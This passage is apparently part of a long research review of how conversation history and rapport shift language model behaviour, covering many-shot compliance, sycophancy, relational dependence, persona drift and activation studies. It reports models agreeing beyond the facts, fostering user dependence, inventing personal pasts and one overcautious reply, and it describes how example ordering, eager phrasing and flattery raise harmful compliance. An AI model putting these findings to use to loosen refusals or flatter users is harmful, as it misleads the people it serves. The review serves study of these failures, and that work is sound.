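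That explanation goes beyond what they measured, and they leave the internal cause open. They compared the replies of three versions of one model and didn't examine the activations. Preference optimisation might have separated refusal from cooperativeness inside the network, or it might have left them connected and made cooperativeness less sensitive to harmless examples. Either change would produce the same replies. Few developers release intermediate versions, so it is also unclear whether other models go through the same stage.

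How a finished chat model responds to harmless compliance depends on how its developer trained it. The finished versions of Llama and Gemma went further than OLMo and became stricter. GPT-OSS still showed slight amplification. Dai and Patel think this may be because its safety training used purely harmful examples and no mixed ones.

### Recent turns and copied phrases

In the data used for the regression, the harmless examples always came first and the harmful ones came immediately before the test question. In a separate experiment, Dai and Patel varied the order of 32 harmless and 32 harmful examples. Llama, OLMo and Gemma complied most when the harmful examples came last, less when the two kinds alternated or were in random order, and least when the harmful examples came first or in the middle. Compliance was higher with the harmful examples last than with them first, by 35 points in Gemma,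 about 19 in Llama and about 13 in OLMo. The order barely affected GPT-OSS.

Putting the harmful examples first had almost the same effect as putting them in the middle, which suggests that their exact position matters little once enough harmless turns separate them from the question. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples, Gemma complied with 51.1% of the questions when the harmful examples came last and with 22–32% in the other arrangements. It complied with 22.4% when given no examples, so the harmful examples had almost no effect in the least effective arrangement.

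This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that one safe example works best at the end of the context. It also means that the effect of a harmless turn can depend on when it occurs. If a model gives one lenient answer and the user then talks about a holiday for half an hour, that answer may lose most of its influence on refusals (the model's stance towards the user need not fade in the same way). But an hour of friendly chat before the lenient answer may do little to reduce its influence if the next risky request comes right after it.

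Dai and Patel also tested whether models that copy the style of earlier answers copy the compliance as well. They began every answer in the examples with either "Answer:" or "Sure I can help with that!" and looked for the same phrase in the final reply. When Llama refused a harmful question, it still began with "Answer:" 86.9% of the time. Even in the contexts that made it stricter than usual, it copied the format in most of its replies. Gemma used "Sure I can help with that!" in only 0.1% of its refusals but in 52.1% of the replies in which it complied.

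A supportive conversation also has a style of endearments, praise and reassurance, which a model may continue without becoming more permissive. Llama's behaviour suggests that a model could tell Ruth it is proud of her honesty and still urge her to ring the prescriber before stopping the tablets. A model like Gemma might instead change tone abruptly when it refuses. A researcher who treats affectionate wording as a sign of a looser policy would misread a model like Llama.

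An eager manner can evidently have its own effect on compliance. Adding "Sure I can help with that!" to the same examples raised harmful compliance by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo but lowered it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma. Dai and Patel suggest that Gemma may have become more cautious because the phrase looked suspicious, or that the phrase disrupted its usual way of answering.

### From ordinary tasks to emotional support

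No published experiment appears to use warm or supportive turns as the harmless demonstrations, although one may exist. The closest evidence comes from studies that add emotional text to a prompt without any earlier exchanges.

In *FreakOut-LLM*, Kuznetsov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) put a short passage of relaxing, stressful or neutral text in the system prompt of ten models and then sent 520 harmful requests. The relaxing passages included a walk in autumn and a tropical beach. Models complied with 1.61% of requests after relaxing text and 1.58% after neutral text, a difference well within chance. After stressful text, such as a description of a military ambush, the rate was 2.61%. The relaxing text therefore didn't weaken refusals. But it lacked most of what makes up rapport, because it expressed no trust in the model and contained no replies for the model to learn from.

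*EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested emotion from the user by adding a statement of distress to the start of requests to two small models. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at or near zero, but both models failed more often to give a real answer to harmless requests. The failure rate rose from 5.7% to 22.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 18.2% to 21.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. In one example, the model comforts the user and ignores the question.

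This seems to conflict with the stress result, especially since both studies included the same two models. But a one-point rise in harmful compliance would be hard to detect in the smaller *EmoRSS* test, and a user who says they are distressed gives the model a reason for care that a war story in the system prompt doesn't.

Friendliness towards the model may have a modest effect. In experiments by Meincke and colleagues, a sentence of appreciation for the model's explanations raised compliance with the drug requests from 19% to 26%. This multiplied the odds of compliance by about 1.5, compared with 5.5 when the model had already answered a related request. The models sometimes recognised the tactic, and one wrote in its reasoning that "The user is trying to butter me up". Because the appreciation was in the same message as the request, the result is better evidence for the influence of the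 latest message (explanation C) than for slow learning. Nobody has shown that repeating such sentences over a long chat has a larger effect.

These results make it unlikely that friendly, helpful turns teach current models a general rule of answering harmful requests. They don't rule out a relationship (explanation B) as the cause, because answering a series of questions about ordinary tasks doesn't imply that the assistant is the user's friend.

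They also provide much less evidence about over-agreement. In Dai and Patel's experiments, the examples that loosened refusals showed the unwanted behaviour itself, and harmless examples had no such effect because they didn't show it. For sycophancy, many supportive turns do show the unwanted behaviour. When the model sides with Ruth against her sister after hearing one account of the quarrel, or accepts without comment that it understands her better than her doctor does, it gives an example of agreeing more than the facts support. A turn that contains no dangerous instructions can therefore still be a harmful example of sycophancy.

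In her last message, Ruth asks for approval of a risky decision, which is closer to the second case. The turns about the draft message probably have little effect on the reply. The turns in which the model took her side are more relevant, and the latest of them would matter most if recency works for agreement as it does for refusals.

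## What does a model carry forward from its own earlier replies?

The model wrote about half of Ruth's transcript, including praise for her honesty and thanks when she compared it favourably with her doctor. If the model infers a relationship from the conversation (explanation B), those replies may be its strongest evidence. But that evidence is its own output, and because models choose their words partly at random, it might have written something else on another evening.

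### Mistaking a choice for a clue

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how a model's own output can mislead it. In its example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. A model learns the game by watching an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, so if the expert opens box 1, the prize must be there. The model then plays without knowing where the prize is and picks box 1 at random. If it treats its own move as evidence of the prize's location, as it did the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1, although the probability is still one half.

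Let $h$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ whatever happens next. The two ways of updating are

$$P(h \mid a, o) \propto P(o \mid h, a)\,P(a \mid h)\,P(h), \qquad P(h \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(o \mid h, a)\,P(h).$$

The first is correct when the expert chose the action, and the second when the model chose it without knowing $h$, which the notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks. The factor $P(a \mid h)$ drops out of the second, so the model can learn from the results of its action but not from its choice of action.

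A simulation with five slot machines shows how the error grows. The best machine pays out on 75% of plays and the others on 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If a model counts its own choices as evidence, each play of a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best, rather than any particular other machine, by six. A loss only divides those odds by three, so playing a machine and losing still doubles them. In one run of 20 plays, the model chose the same wrong machine 19 times.

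A conversation can be treated in the same way. The log-likelihood ratio for a permissive assistant $c$ over a careful one $c'$ splits into a part from the user's messages $u_i$ and a part from the model's replies $r_i$:

$$\log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')} = \sum_i \log \frac{p(u_i \mid x_{<i}, c)}{p(u_i \mid x_{<i}, c')} + \sum_i \log \frac{p(r_i \mid x_{<i}, u_i, c)}{p(r_i \mid x_{<i}, u_i, c')}$$

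When a model answers a question about the world, it shouldn't treat its own earlier replies as evidence. If it tells Ruth that the tablets are probably doing little for her, that doesn't make the claim any more likely to be true.

A relationship is less clear-cut, because what people say to each other partly creates it. Ortega and colleagues note that the right way to update depends on what causes what, and that learning from an action is correct if the action itself determines the hidden fact. After twenty affectionate turns, a model can correctly infer that the conversation is affectionate, but it would be wrong to treat that affection as a reason to believe that stopping the tablets is safe.

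They expect the error to be small when the user's messages contain a lot of information about the hidden fact, and large when those messages are ambiguous. If Ruth had described a planned reduction agreed with her doctor, the model's earlier guesses would hardly matter. But she said little about the risks of stopping, so the model's own words can have more influence.

Chat models don't handle their own words and other people's in quite the same way, though this argument assumes they do. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain models were about the next token while reading different texts. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read answers to the same 20 prompts from itself and four other chat models, and was least uncertain when reading its own. Each of the other four was also least uncertain with its own text. The version of Llama without chat training showed no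 such difference. In OLMo, the effect first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, and later training strengthened it.

A model that recognises its own words could discount them as evidence. But G. and Lindsey found greater confidence about what comes next, which might equally make the model harder to redirect. Their result also means that a model may process invented replies differently from those it wrote, so experiments that insert an invented friendship into a conversation could underestimate or overestimate the effect of a real one.

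### Taking the replies out

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models rely on their earlier replies by removing those replies from real conversations about subjects such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. Four models answered each message with the full history, and then with every earlier reply replaced by a placeholder or a one-sentence summary. GPT-5 judged which answer was better. Quality fell modestly with placeholders in the main comparison, but answers based on summaries were often as good as or better than those based on the full history.

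In conversations like these, models evidently need little of the wording of their earlier replies, but they still follow it. In 14.3% of 729 replies from GPT-5.2, the researchers found that an error, assumption or habit from an earlier reply had carried over where it didn't belong. Most often, the model kept using its earlier approach after the user had asked for something different. In one case, a user switched data analysis methods, and the new code kept a setting that belonged to the old method.

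The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and all 96 cases they retested disappeared. Length alone therefore didn't cause them, but this result was almost guaranteed because nothing can carry over from a reply that has been removed. In the most interesting response, GPT-5.2 apologized for filler it had never written, saying that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies".

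*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's earlier replies change its final answer. Five models worked on tasks that a user revealed piece by piece. The researchers then replayed the same user messages, replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. But among tasks scored as pass or fail, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Repeating "Acknowledged" to match the length of the original replies barely changed the effect.

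They also took 237 conversations that had gone badly, changed one reply at a time, and let the model rewrite everything after it. On average, 31.5% of these changes improved the result, 10.8% made it worse, and the rest had no effect. Some of the improvement was luck, because a failed conversation sometimes succeeds when it is rerun. In a control with one model, Qwen3-14B, changing a reply raised the score by 0.085 more than rerunning the conversation unchanged.

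A reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no bearing on whether changing it helped. A single reply can therefore change the outcome of a conversation many turns later, while most other replies have no effect. In Ruth's case, the reply that accepted the comparison with her doctor could matter more than all the sympathy about her sleep. This is an extrapolation, because the tasks involved database queries and arithmetic rather than emotional support.

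### Refusing again, agreeing again

In *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026), Simhi, Barez and colleagues studied two of the four outcomes, harmful requests and over-agreement. They ran conversations of 20 alternating messages and tested whether a model that had just shown a behaviour was more likely to show it again. One way to express the result is the probability of the behaviour after a reply that showed it, minus its probability after a reply that didn't. If earlier replies have no influence, the difference is zero.

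Three open models were 57 to 59 percentage points more likely to refuse after a refusal than after an answer. But the researchers had placed similar questions next to each other, so a model might have refused two in a row because both were dangerous. They therefore ran a second test on Llama-3.1-8B, comparing its replies to the same question after different earlier behaviour.

| Behaviour | Three models, similar questions in a row | Llama, same question |
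|---|---|---|
| Refusal (two datasets) | +57, +59 | +17, +5 |
| Sycophancy, user suggests the right answer | +33 | +20 |
| Sycophancy, user suggests a wrong answer | +14 | +13 |
| False answers to trivia (two datasets) | +13, +12 | +3, +3 |

The columns cover different models, so the comparison is rough, but the questions seem to account for most of the apparent persistence of refusal and less of the persistence of sycophancy. This fits the earlier suspicion that a supportive chat can teach over-agreement more easily than harmful compliance. The effect isn't universal, since the difference when the user suggested a wrong answer was only 5 points in GPT-5 and slightly below zero in Claude Opus 4.5.

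The most recent reply had the most influence, and replies two or three turns back had less. When the researchers shuffled the questions so that the topic kept changing, the persistence largely disappeared. They attribute this to the loss of a coherent context. But shuffling also separates similar questions, so it removes the false persistence created by asking them close together, along with any real persistence.

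The assistant's earlier stance can also affect later replies after a memory system condenses the conversation. *Recalling Too Well* tested Zep, a product that stores notes for later use, and reports a sycophancy rate on moral questions of 24.8% when the assistant had earlier supported the user's misconception and 15.7% when the assistant had challenged it. If the user then admitted the mistake, the rate fell sharply in every system tested.

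### Beliefs that shift as the context grows

A model could also start to over-agree because its position on a subject changes during the conversation. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and contentious safety requests, had them discuss the subject with another model, then asked again. After a debate, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%.

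The researchers also had the other model use specific persuasion methods over ten rounds. Appeals to empathy changed GPT-5's position in 65.7% of cases, while factual information did so in 72.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its position slightly more often with empathy (29.3%) than with information (27.2%). Empathy here meant encouraging the model to take other people's perspective, so these results are only weak evidence about the effect of befriending it. They do suggest that an emotional approach isn't needed to change a model's position substantially.

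The models' stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, but their actions, such as which tool they chose for a task, kept changing as the conversation went on. Researchers who measure only stated positions could therefore conclude too soon that the effect has levelled off.

These changes don't always loosen a policy. Claude often refused the safety requests, and its refusals could persuade the other model that a request was harmful. A debate also contains both sides' arguments, and the experiment didn't separate the effect of the opponent's arguments from the effect of the model's own.

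Reading alone can shift a model's stated views. Grok 4 changed its stated position on 27.2% of policy questions after reading long political texts. Hiding the sentences most closely related to a question had no consistent effect, and Geng and colleagues suggest that the general framing of the material matters more than particular facts. If so, a model could absorb the outlook of a conversation even if no message argues for it. But the researchers measured each shift straight after the discussion or reading, so their results don't show how long it lasts.

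### From "call your sister" to "you only have me"

*Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (Chen, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about a lasting relationship. Relational positioning is where a reply places the assistant among the people in the user's life. On Chen's scale, 0 means the reply actively sends the user towards other people, 3 is neutral, and 6 means the assistant presents itself as the user's only support.

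The scale deliberately does not measure warmth. A tender reply to Ruth could score near 0 if it reminded her that her sister still cares about her, but 6 if it told her that nobody else understands. Chen used other models as judges and first tested them on hand-written replies. The judges correctly separated curt replies that presented the assistant as the user's only support from warm replies that encouraged the user to seek support elsewhere.

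This makes the scale useful for the fourth outcome, dropped relational boundaries, which a general safety score can miss. In one test, a reply that promised a distressed user unconditional availability received full marks on a rubric for emotionally secure behaviour but scored 4 on relational positioning.

Chen tested whether a stance lasts by using system prompts to make the assistant foster dependence in some conversations and keep boundaries in others. Chen then replaced these prompts with a generic one and continued both kinds of conversation with identical neutral turns. At various points, Chen measured the stance by putting the same neutral question to a disposable copy of the conversation. Ding and colleagues used a similar off-trajectory probe in their coding session.

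The two stances stayed about 60 points apart on a 100-point index. After the original prompt was gone, the dependent stance kept 90–96% of its initial displacement and the boundary-keeping stance kept 63–77%. Shuffling the turns that established a stance did not remove the difference. The effect reached its full size within about six turns and didn't grow further in conversations of up to 36 turns. Chen calls this a history-carried lock-in.

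The stance persisted after the prompt was removed, as we would expect if the model uses its own earlier replies as evidence for how to respond. The replies it wrote under the prompt are still in the transcript, and the model reads them each time it answers. But the transcript also contains the user's messages. Chen removed and shuffled turns without testing the user's and the model's turns separately, so we can't say how much of the effect comes from the model's own replies.

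Chen also disturbed an established stance with contrary turns. The stance barely rebounded while those turns stayed in the conversation, but removing them restored it. The recovery isn't surprising, because removal leaves nearly the same transcript as before. The lack of rebound is more informative, since it means that continuing the conversation doesn't by itself restore the stance.

System prompts are an artificial way to start a relationship, so Chen also used existing conversations in which the assistant already encouraged dependence. When a generic assistant continued them, its stance kept 93% of the original displacement through the neutral turns. No stance of encouraging dependence formed when the history came from real emotional-support conversations between people. The human supporters had kept referring the person to others, and the model continued to do so.

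This last result may be the study's most important for the rapport hypothesis, because support by itself didn't produce a looser policy. Those conversations contained plenty of disclosure and comfort, but the supporter's replies also demonstrated a boundary, and the model continued to follow it. If the model had answered Ruth's remark about her doctor by encouraging her to tell the doctor how flat she felt, an equally warm conversation might have left the model's limits intact or even strengthened them.

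### An invented past

Chen found that a model can also add to the evidence for a friendship by inventing a personal life. When a user described a personal experience and invited the model to respond in kind, a reasoning model invented autobiographical details, including pets, a working-class childhood and a recent break-up, in about 40% of turns. A model might answer Ruth's story about her sister by describing a quarrel with an invented sister.

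The role-play instructions explain part of this, but the rate was still 22% with a plain assistant prompt. Adding an instruction not to claim a personal past reduced it from 39% to 1%, but an unrelated instruction had no such effect. There were almost no inventions in an earlier version of the test, because its users asked for reliance and didn't invite the model to share anything. The inventions therefore seem to depend a lot on what the user has just invited, which fits the latest message (explanation C) better than a slowly growing bond.

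Once an invented memory of a sister is in the transcript, the model can use it as evidence in every later reply. To stay consistent with it, the model has to write as someone who has a sister. This could strengthen the relationship the model infers, but Chen didn't establish that it does. The test for a link with dependence used 19 pairs of conversations and was inconclusive because the data fit an effect and no effect about equally well.

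### How far to trust the lock-in

The models in the lock-in tests had 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chat models, and might be easier to pull into a role. The scale is also reliable only for extreme replies. Human raters agreed well on those (0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but no better than chance on replies in the middle. This doesn't undermine the 60-point gap, which is between extremes, but the scale can't be used to track a gradual shift through the middle, where many real conversations probably are.

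Seeing the whole conversation didn't help the judges agree. Their scores for 84 middling replies differed by an average of 1.06 points, compared with 1.07 when they saw only the reply. Chen suggests that the meaning of such replies depends on the user's circumstances. "I'm here for you" is harmless to someone with close friends but may be less so to someone who has nobody else.

The size of the lock-in also depends on the test. In a separate comparison, the relational stance kept 46% of its displacement after the prompt was removed, less than facts about the user (78%) or preferences about topics (58%). In shorter contexts, Chen found that models returned to a single resting point, with the effect of an assertion fading by about 80% per turn. Chen attributes the contrast to context length, but length does not easily explain a lock-in that is complete after six turns, so differences between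 the tests may also be responsible. Chen has withdrawn an early claim that the short-context data showed two stable states.

Some conversations may show less persistence. The fictional characters in *Persistent Personas* faded over a hundred rounds, although they came from a system prompt rather than from the conversation history. If the latest message matters as much as Lu and colleagues found, Chen's neutral turns may have preserved the stance partly because they didn't prompt a different one.

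The lock-in also did not clearly extend to safety in general. On CURATe, a separate benchmark, Chen introduced a third party whose interests conflicted with the user's safety. DeepSeek's pass rate went from 91% to 86% (p = 0.30) and Qwen's from 100% to 99%. These results can't rule out a real drop of a few points, but they give no good reason to think that a dependent relationship makes a model answer harmful requests.

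### Six turns or a hundred examples?

Chen's results resemble many-shot learning in some respects. A stance builds up from text in the context, the weights stay the same, and the effect lasts as long as the text stays there. Any inference from accumulated evidence would have these properties.

Chen's effect was complete within about six turns. In Bigelow and colleagues' persona experiments, by contrast, the effect of demonstrations on a small model grew over dozens of examples, and the attacks that Anil and colleagues studied kept getting stronger with longer contexts. Shuffling the turns that established the stance also made no difference to it, whereas refusals are sensitive to which examples come last.

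The simple Bayesian formula can fit both findings if each turn is strong evidence about the relationship. Suppose the log-odds of "this is a close friendship" start at −4 and every affectionate turn adds 2. After two turns the odds are even, after four the probability is 98%, and after six it is above 99.9%, so further turns can't visibly raise it. The order of the turns doesn't matter either, because their contributions are simply added together. The findings don't fit a combination of slower growth, in which each demonstration adds less than the one before, and extra weight for recent text.

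The effect grows with the number of turns, as the rapport hypothesis requires, but levels off after about six. This pattern favours explanation B, that the model infers a relationship, over explanation A, that it gradually learns from compliance.

On this account, evidence keeps accumulating after the measured stance has levelled off, so rapport built over 36 turns should be harder to undo than rapport built over six. Chen didn't test this, having measured how dependent the stance was but not how many contrary turns it would take to reverse it. Chen's finding that order made no difference is also limited. The establishing turns were shuffled only among themselves, and the neutral turns always came afterwards, so the test doesn't show whether a recent boundary would outweigh earlier intimacy.

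### Does drift settle by itself?

Evidence that drift stops on its own also counts against the lock-in claim. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) compared models with a fixed reference, GPT-4.1. At each turn $t$, they gave the tested model and GPT-4.1 the same history and calculated the divergence $D_t$ between their next-token predictions. In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for a more conversational style and personal anecdotes.

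Over eight turns, the divergence moved up and down but didn't keep growing. To describe this, the researchers fitted the equation

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b D_t + \eta_t,$$

where $\eta_t$ is noise. If $b$ is negative, a large divergence tends to be followed by a fall, and the divergence settles around $-a/b$. For Llama-3.1-70B, $a$ was 15.5 and $b$ was −1.05, which gives an equilibrium of about 14.8. They interpret the negative slope as a restoring force.

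That interpretation goes too far. Moving $D_t$ to the right-hand side gives $D_{t+1} = a + (1 + b)D_t + \eta_t$, so when $b$ is close to −1, the next value hardly depends on the current one. Unrelated random numbers would produce the same slope with nothing pulling them back. For Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, $b$ was −2.44, which taken literally would mean ever larger swings. Eight turns per conversation are enough to support the claim that divergence stayed within bounds, but not to establish much about what kept it there.

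Reminders of the goal had mixed effects. In simulated customer-service conversations, they reduced the average divergence by 6–12%. In the bullet-point task, they lowered the estimated equilibrium for Llama-3.1-8B from 20.4 to 17.6 but slightly raised the larger Llama's, to 15.7.

The two studies differ over what happens to a model that has been pushed away from its usual behaviour, but only Chen tested this with two contrasting histories. Dongre and colleagues didn't start the same model from two different relationships and check whether its behaviour converged, so the equilibrium doesn't refute the lock-in. A stance that stops deepening after six turns has also settled, in a sense. A model's drift might level off at a point that depends on the kind of conversation, without the model returning to its usual behaviour.

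### Drift with no human in the conversation

Some of what looks like a response to the user may be the model's own tendency. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate each other on 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They looked for attractor states, which are sets of behaviours that conversations settle into from different starting points. To do this, they converted each reply to a vector that represents its meaning and removed the part due to the topic.

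When two copies of the same model talked, their replies moved from a common starting region to a region characteristic of that model. Each model's final replies were closer to one another than to any other model's. The same happened when the researchers dropped the opposing roles and let the copies just discuss the topic. No person had confided in these models or needed comfort from them, so a long conversation can change a model's manner without human rapport.

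Different models also influenced each other. On average, their final replies were 23.6% closer together than when each had talked to its own copy. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way towards its partners, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved only about a quarter. Flattery spread too, with models flattering more when they talked to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5 than when they talked to their own copies.

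The best-known case involves much warmer conversations. Ko and Geiping describe Anthropic's 2025 finding that conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 usually moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to little more than symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly amplified the other's positive tone. No human took part, but the copies' gratitude became part of the transcript, so the finding can't show that a model drifts this way without warm text to respond to.

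For Ruth, the equivalent would be a model that tends slightly toward praise, and she returns its compliments. Her thanks would prompt more praise, and her messages and the model's replies would both grow warmer, even though neither began with much affection. But a warmer manner doesn't necessarily bring more extreme opinions. When Ko and Geiping had models discuss topics without assigning them sides, the models settled at their own typical positions and didn't keep pushing each other further.

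## What happens inside a model during an emotional conversation?

A model's replies can show that its behaviour has changed, but they give only indirect evidence about why. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also record its activations and see whether they shift during a conversation. Lu and colleagues did this with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, measuring where each reply fell along a direction they call the Assistant Axis.

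### Building the Assistant Axis

The axis comes from comparing a model that answers as itself with the same model playing someone else. The researchers used a list of 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and hive, with five system prompts for each. Under every prompt, the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model picked out the answers that took on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the tokens in those answers. They did the same for answers the model gave as its usual self. The axis is the difference:

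$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar{h}_r$$

Here $\bar{h}_{\text{default}}$ is the average activation of the default assistant, $\bar{h}_r$ is the average for role $r$, and $R$ is the number of roles the model fully took on. To place a reply on the axis, the researchers average its activations into one vector $h$ and calculate the dot product $\langle h, v \rangle$, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. This value is called the projection, and a higher projection means the model is closer to its default character.

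A separate analysis supports this reading of the axis. The researchers looked for the direction along which the roles differed most, without specifying which character was the assistant. That direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the default assistant was close to the consultant end. Steering along the axis also changed behaviour. When the researchers asked Qwen its name while it was playing a debugger, it normally answered "Qwen". When they steered it away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

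When the researchers steered two models that had not yet had assistant training towards the assistant end of the axis, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants, and as friendly, kind and helpful. A model can therefore be kind while staying at the assistant end, and a falling projection doesn't mean that it has grown fond of the user.

The axis is also one of several that researchers could have defined. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction from assistant and role-play activations, but uses it only as a measuring scale and doesn't treat it as the one direction that represents the assistant.

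### Which conversations caused drift

To see how the projection changes over a conversation, Lu and colleagues had other models play the user for up to 15 turns. They covered four kinds of conversation, with 100 of each: coding, writing, emotional problems and philosophical discussion of AI. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 each played the user in a separate run, so that the result would not depend on how any one model plays the user.

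In coding and writing conversations, the replies drifted slightly but stayed in the default assistant's range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they ended up much further from the default assistant. This happened in all three models and with all three simulated users, although Llama drifted further in the philosophical conversations than in the therapy-like ones. Length can't explain the difference, since the coding conversations were just as long. The fading influence of a system prompt can't explain it either, because the models didn't have one.

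On a closely related axis, projections in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations often fell as the conversation continued, but some were already low at the start, so not all of the difference built up over time.

These conversations also contained less rapport than you might expect from therapy. One simulated user was a graduate student who turned to the model late at night, when their therapist wasn't available, to talk about a fear of failure. But the instructions for every simulated user included "Do not be polite" and called for mainly directives and few pleasantries. So the model drifted with users who confided in it rather curtly. Affection and thanks evidently aren't necessary for the drift, but this experiment can't show whether they would increase it.

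A steady projection doesn't guarantee steady behaviour either. Ding and colleagues found drift after long coding sessions, including in tests that needed no judge model, such as whether a reply kept to a simple output format.

### The latest message against the conversation so far

The result most relevant to rapport comes from 15,000 user messages in these conversations. Lu and colleagues used a small model to convert each message into a vector representing its meaning, then tested how well that vector predicted the next reply's position on the axis. It explained 53% to 77% of the variation in that position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply.

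They conclude that the model's position depends most strongly on the latest message (explanation C) and less on where the model was before. To see why, let $p_t$ be the position of reply $t$ and $u_t$ the user message before it. If each message pushed the model a certain distance from wherever it already was, then

$$p_t = p_{t-1} + g(u_t), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_t - p_{t-1} = g(u_t).$$

The message would then predict the movement very well, and the measured 10% counts against this. If the latest message alone fixed the position, then

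$$p_t = f(u_t), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_t - p_{t-1} = f(u_t) - f(u_{t-1}).$$

Now the message predicts the position well but the movement poorly, because the movement depends just as much on the previous message. This matches the pattern in the data.

But the same numbers fit a model that takes the whole conversation into account. Under the second equation, the latest message should explain a share $(1-\rho)/2$ of the movement, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the effects of consecutive messages. A share of 10% would mean $\rho$ is 0.8. Random variation in the replies would lower this estimate, but consecutive messages would still have to have quite similar effects. If the messages in a conversation are that alike, the latest one represents the rest fairly well.

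Suppose, with invented numbers, that each message in a therapy-like chat would by itself put the reply at −3, and each message in a coding chat would put it at +1. A model that responded only to the latest message would stay at −3 in the first chat and +1 in the second, and so would a model that responded to the average of all the messages so far. Telling them apart requires a chat where the latest message would have a different effect from the earlier ones, such as a coding question after an hour of confiding.

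Subject matter alone may explain much of the latest message's apparent ability to predict the reply's position. *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* projected Gemma 2 27B's activations onto the main directions along which personality traits differ. When simulated users had no particular personality, topic category explained 53–64% of the variation. Lu and colleagues' regression pooled conversations on four very different subjects, so a message could predict the reply's position largely because it reflected the type of conversation.

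One of Lu and colleagues' case studies comes closer to separating the effect of the latest message from that of the history. They first told Qwen to play an information broker who deals in insider trading, which moved it far from the assistant end. Questions about the broker's background moved it further, and ordinary requests for explanations brought it back, so the latest message clearly mattered. But the return took several turns. Qwen had consistently answered unethical requests earlier, and after enough explanations it refused a request about a fake passport in half of the reruns. This is only one conversation, and it began with an attack, but it suggests that both the latest message and the history have an influence.

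The conversation history can also affect the reply by affecting what the user writes. Lu and colleagues found that disclosures of vulnerability and demands that a model describe its inner experience tended to move models away from the assistant end. Bounded tasks and practical questions kept models near that end. By this pattern, Ruth's request for help with a message to her sister should have brought the model back towards its default, and her final plea should have moved it away. If twenty warm turns led her to write that plea, rapport would have contributed to the looser reply even if the model had responded only to her last message. The regression can't measure this indirect effect, because the history had already influenced every message in the data.

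### Holding the latest message fixed

Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, made part of the missing comparison by putting the same test messages after different histories. They studied replies, not activations. Their simulated users disclosed things at four depths, from public facts about themselves to emotional vulnerability. The study compared users who opened up gradually with users who had been vulnerable from the start, and users who withdrew gradually with users who had kept to public facts throughout.

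The conversation history made a significant difference in 119 of 832 comparisons across four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and 26 measures of behaviour. A model that responded only to the latest message would have shown almost no significant differences. The measure that differed most often, in 18 of 32 comparisons, was whether the model accepted or challenged the user's view of things, which is closely related to over-agreement.

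The amount of vulnerability in the chat history seemed to matter more than the order of the disclosures. Reordering them made a difference in only 6 of 832 comparisons, while changing both their depth and the number of turns spent at that depth did so in 85 of 416. The researchers interpret this as an effect of accumulated exposure, but acknowledge that depth, duration and recency could each be responsible. When they varied only the average depth and kept the deepest disclosure and its position the same, just 10 of 1,248 comparisons differed.

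The effect also outlasted the vulnerable messages. The researchers compared a user who opened up and then returned to everyday matters with one who stayed shallow throughout. They found 38 differences at the end of the vulnerable stretch, counting each measure separately for each model. Four shallow turns later, 30 of these were still detectable, although the typical difference had shrunk to 58% of its original size. The latest message alone can't easily explain this persistence, but the shrinkage suggests that recent messages have more influence than earlier ones.

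Greater sensitivity to history doesn't always mean a looser policy. In one example, a more emotional history made Qwen3-32B less agreeable. When a user said they were concentrating on work and climbing, the model praised this as a smart way to manage their energy after a history of gradual disclosure, but suggested they were hiding from their feelings after a history of constant vulnerability. In another example, the history made GPT-5.6 Sol more cautious, perhaps excessively so. It brought up a user's panic attacks several turns after they were mentioned, when the user only needed to find some project instructions, and advised them to stop and ask a trusted adult for help if the search set off another attack.

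GPT-4.1 provides an example in the other direction. Before an emotional disclosure, it gave a user brisk encouragement about keeping to a tight budget for a loft. When the budget came up again afterwards, it consoled them about how hard it was to see the goal slipping away. In this sense, the conversation stayed more emotional for at least several turns. But consoling someone about a budget does no obvious harm, and Kwok and colleagues didn't test dangerous requests.

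### Does distance from the assistant lead to harm?

Drift along the axis matters for safety only if it changes what the model will do. To test this, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 role prompts with 10 harmless questions, which put the models at many positions on the axis. In the second turn, they asked one of 440 harmful questions, and they counted the harmful answers.

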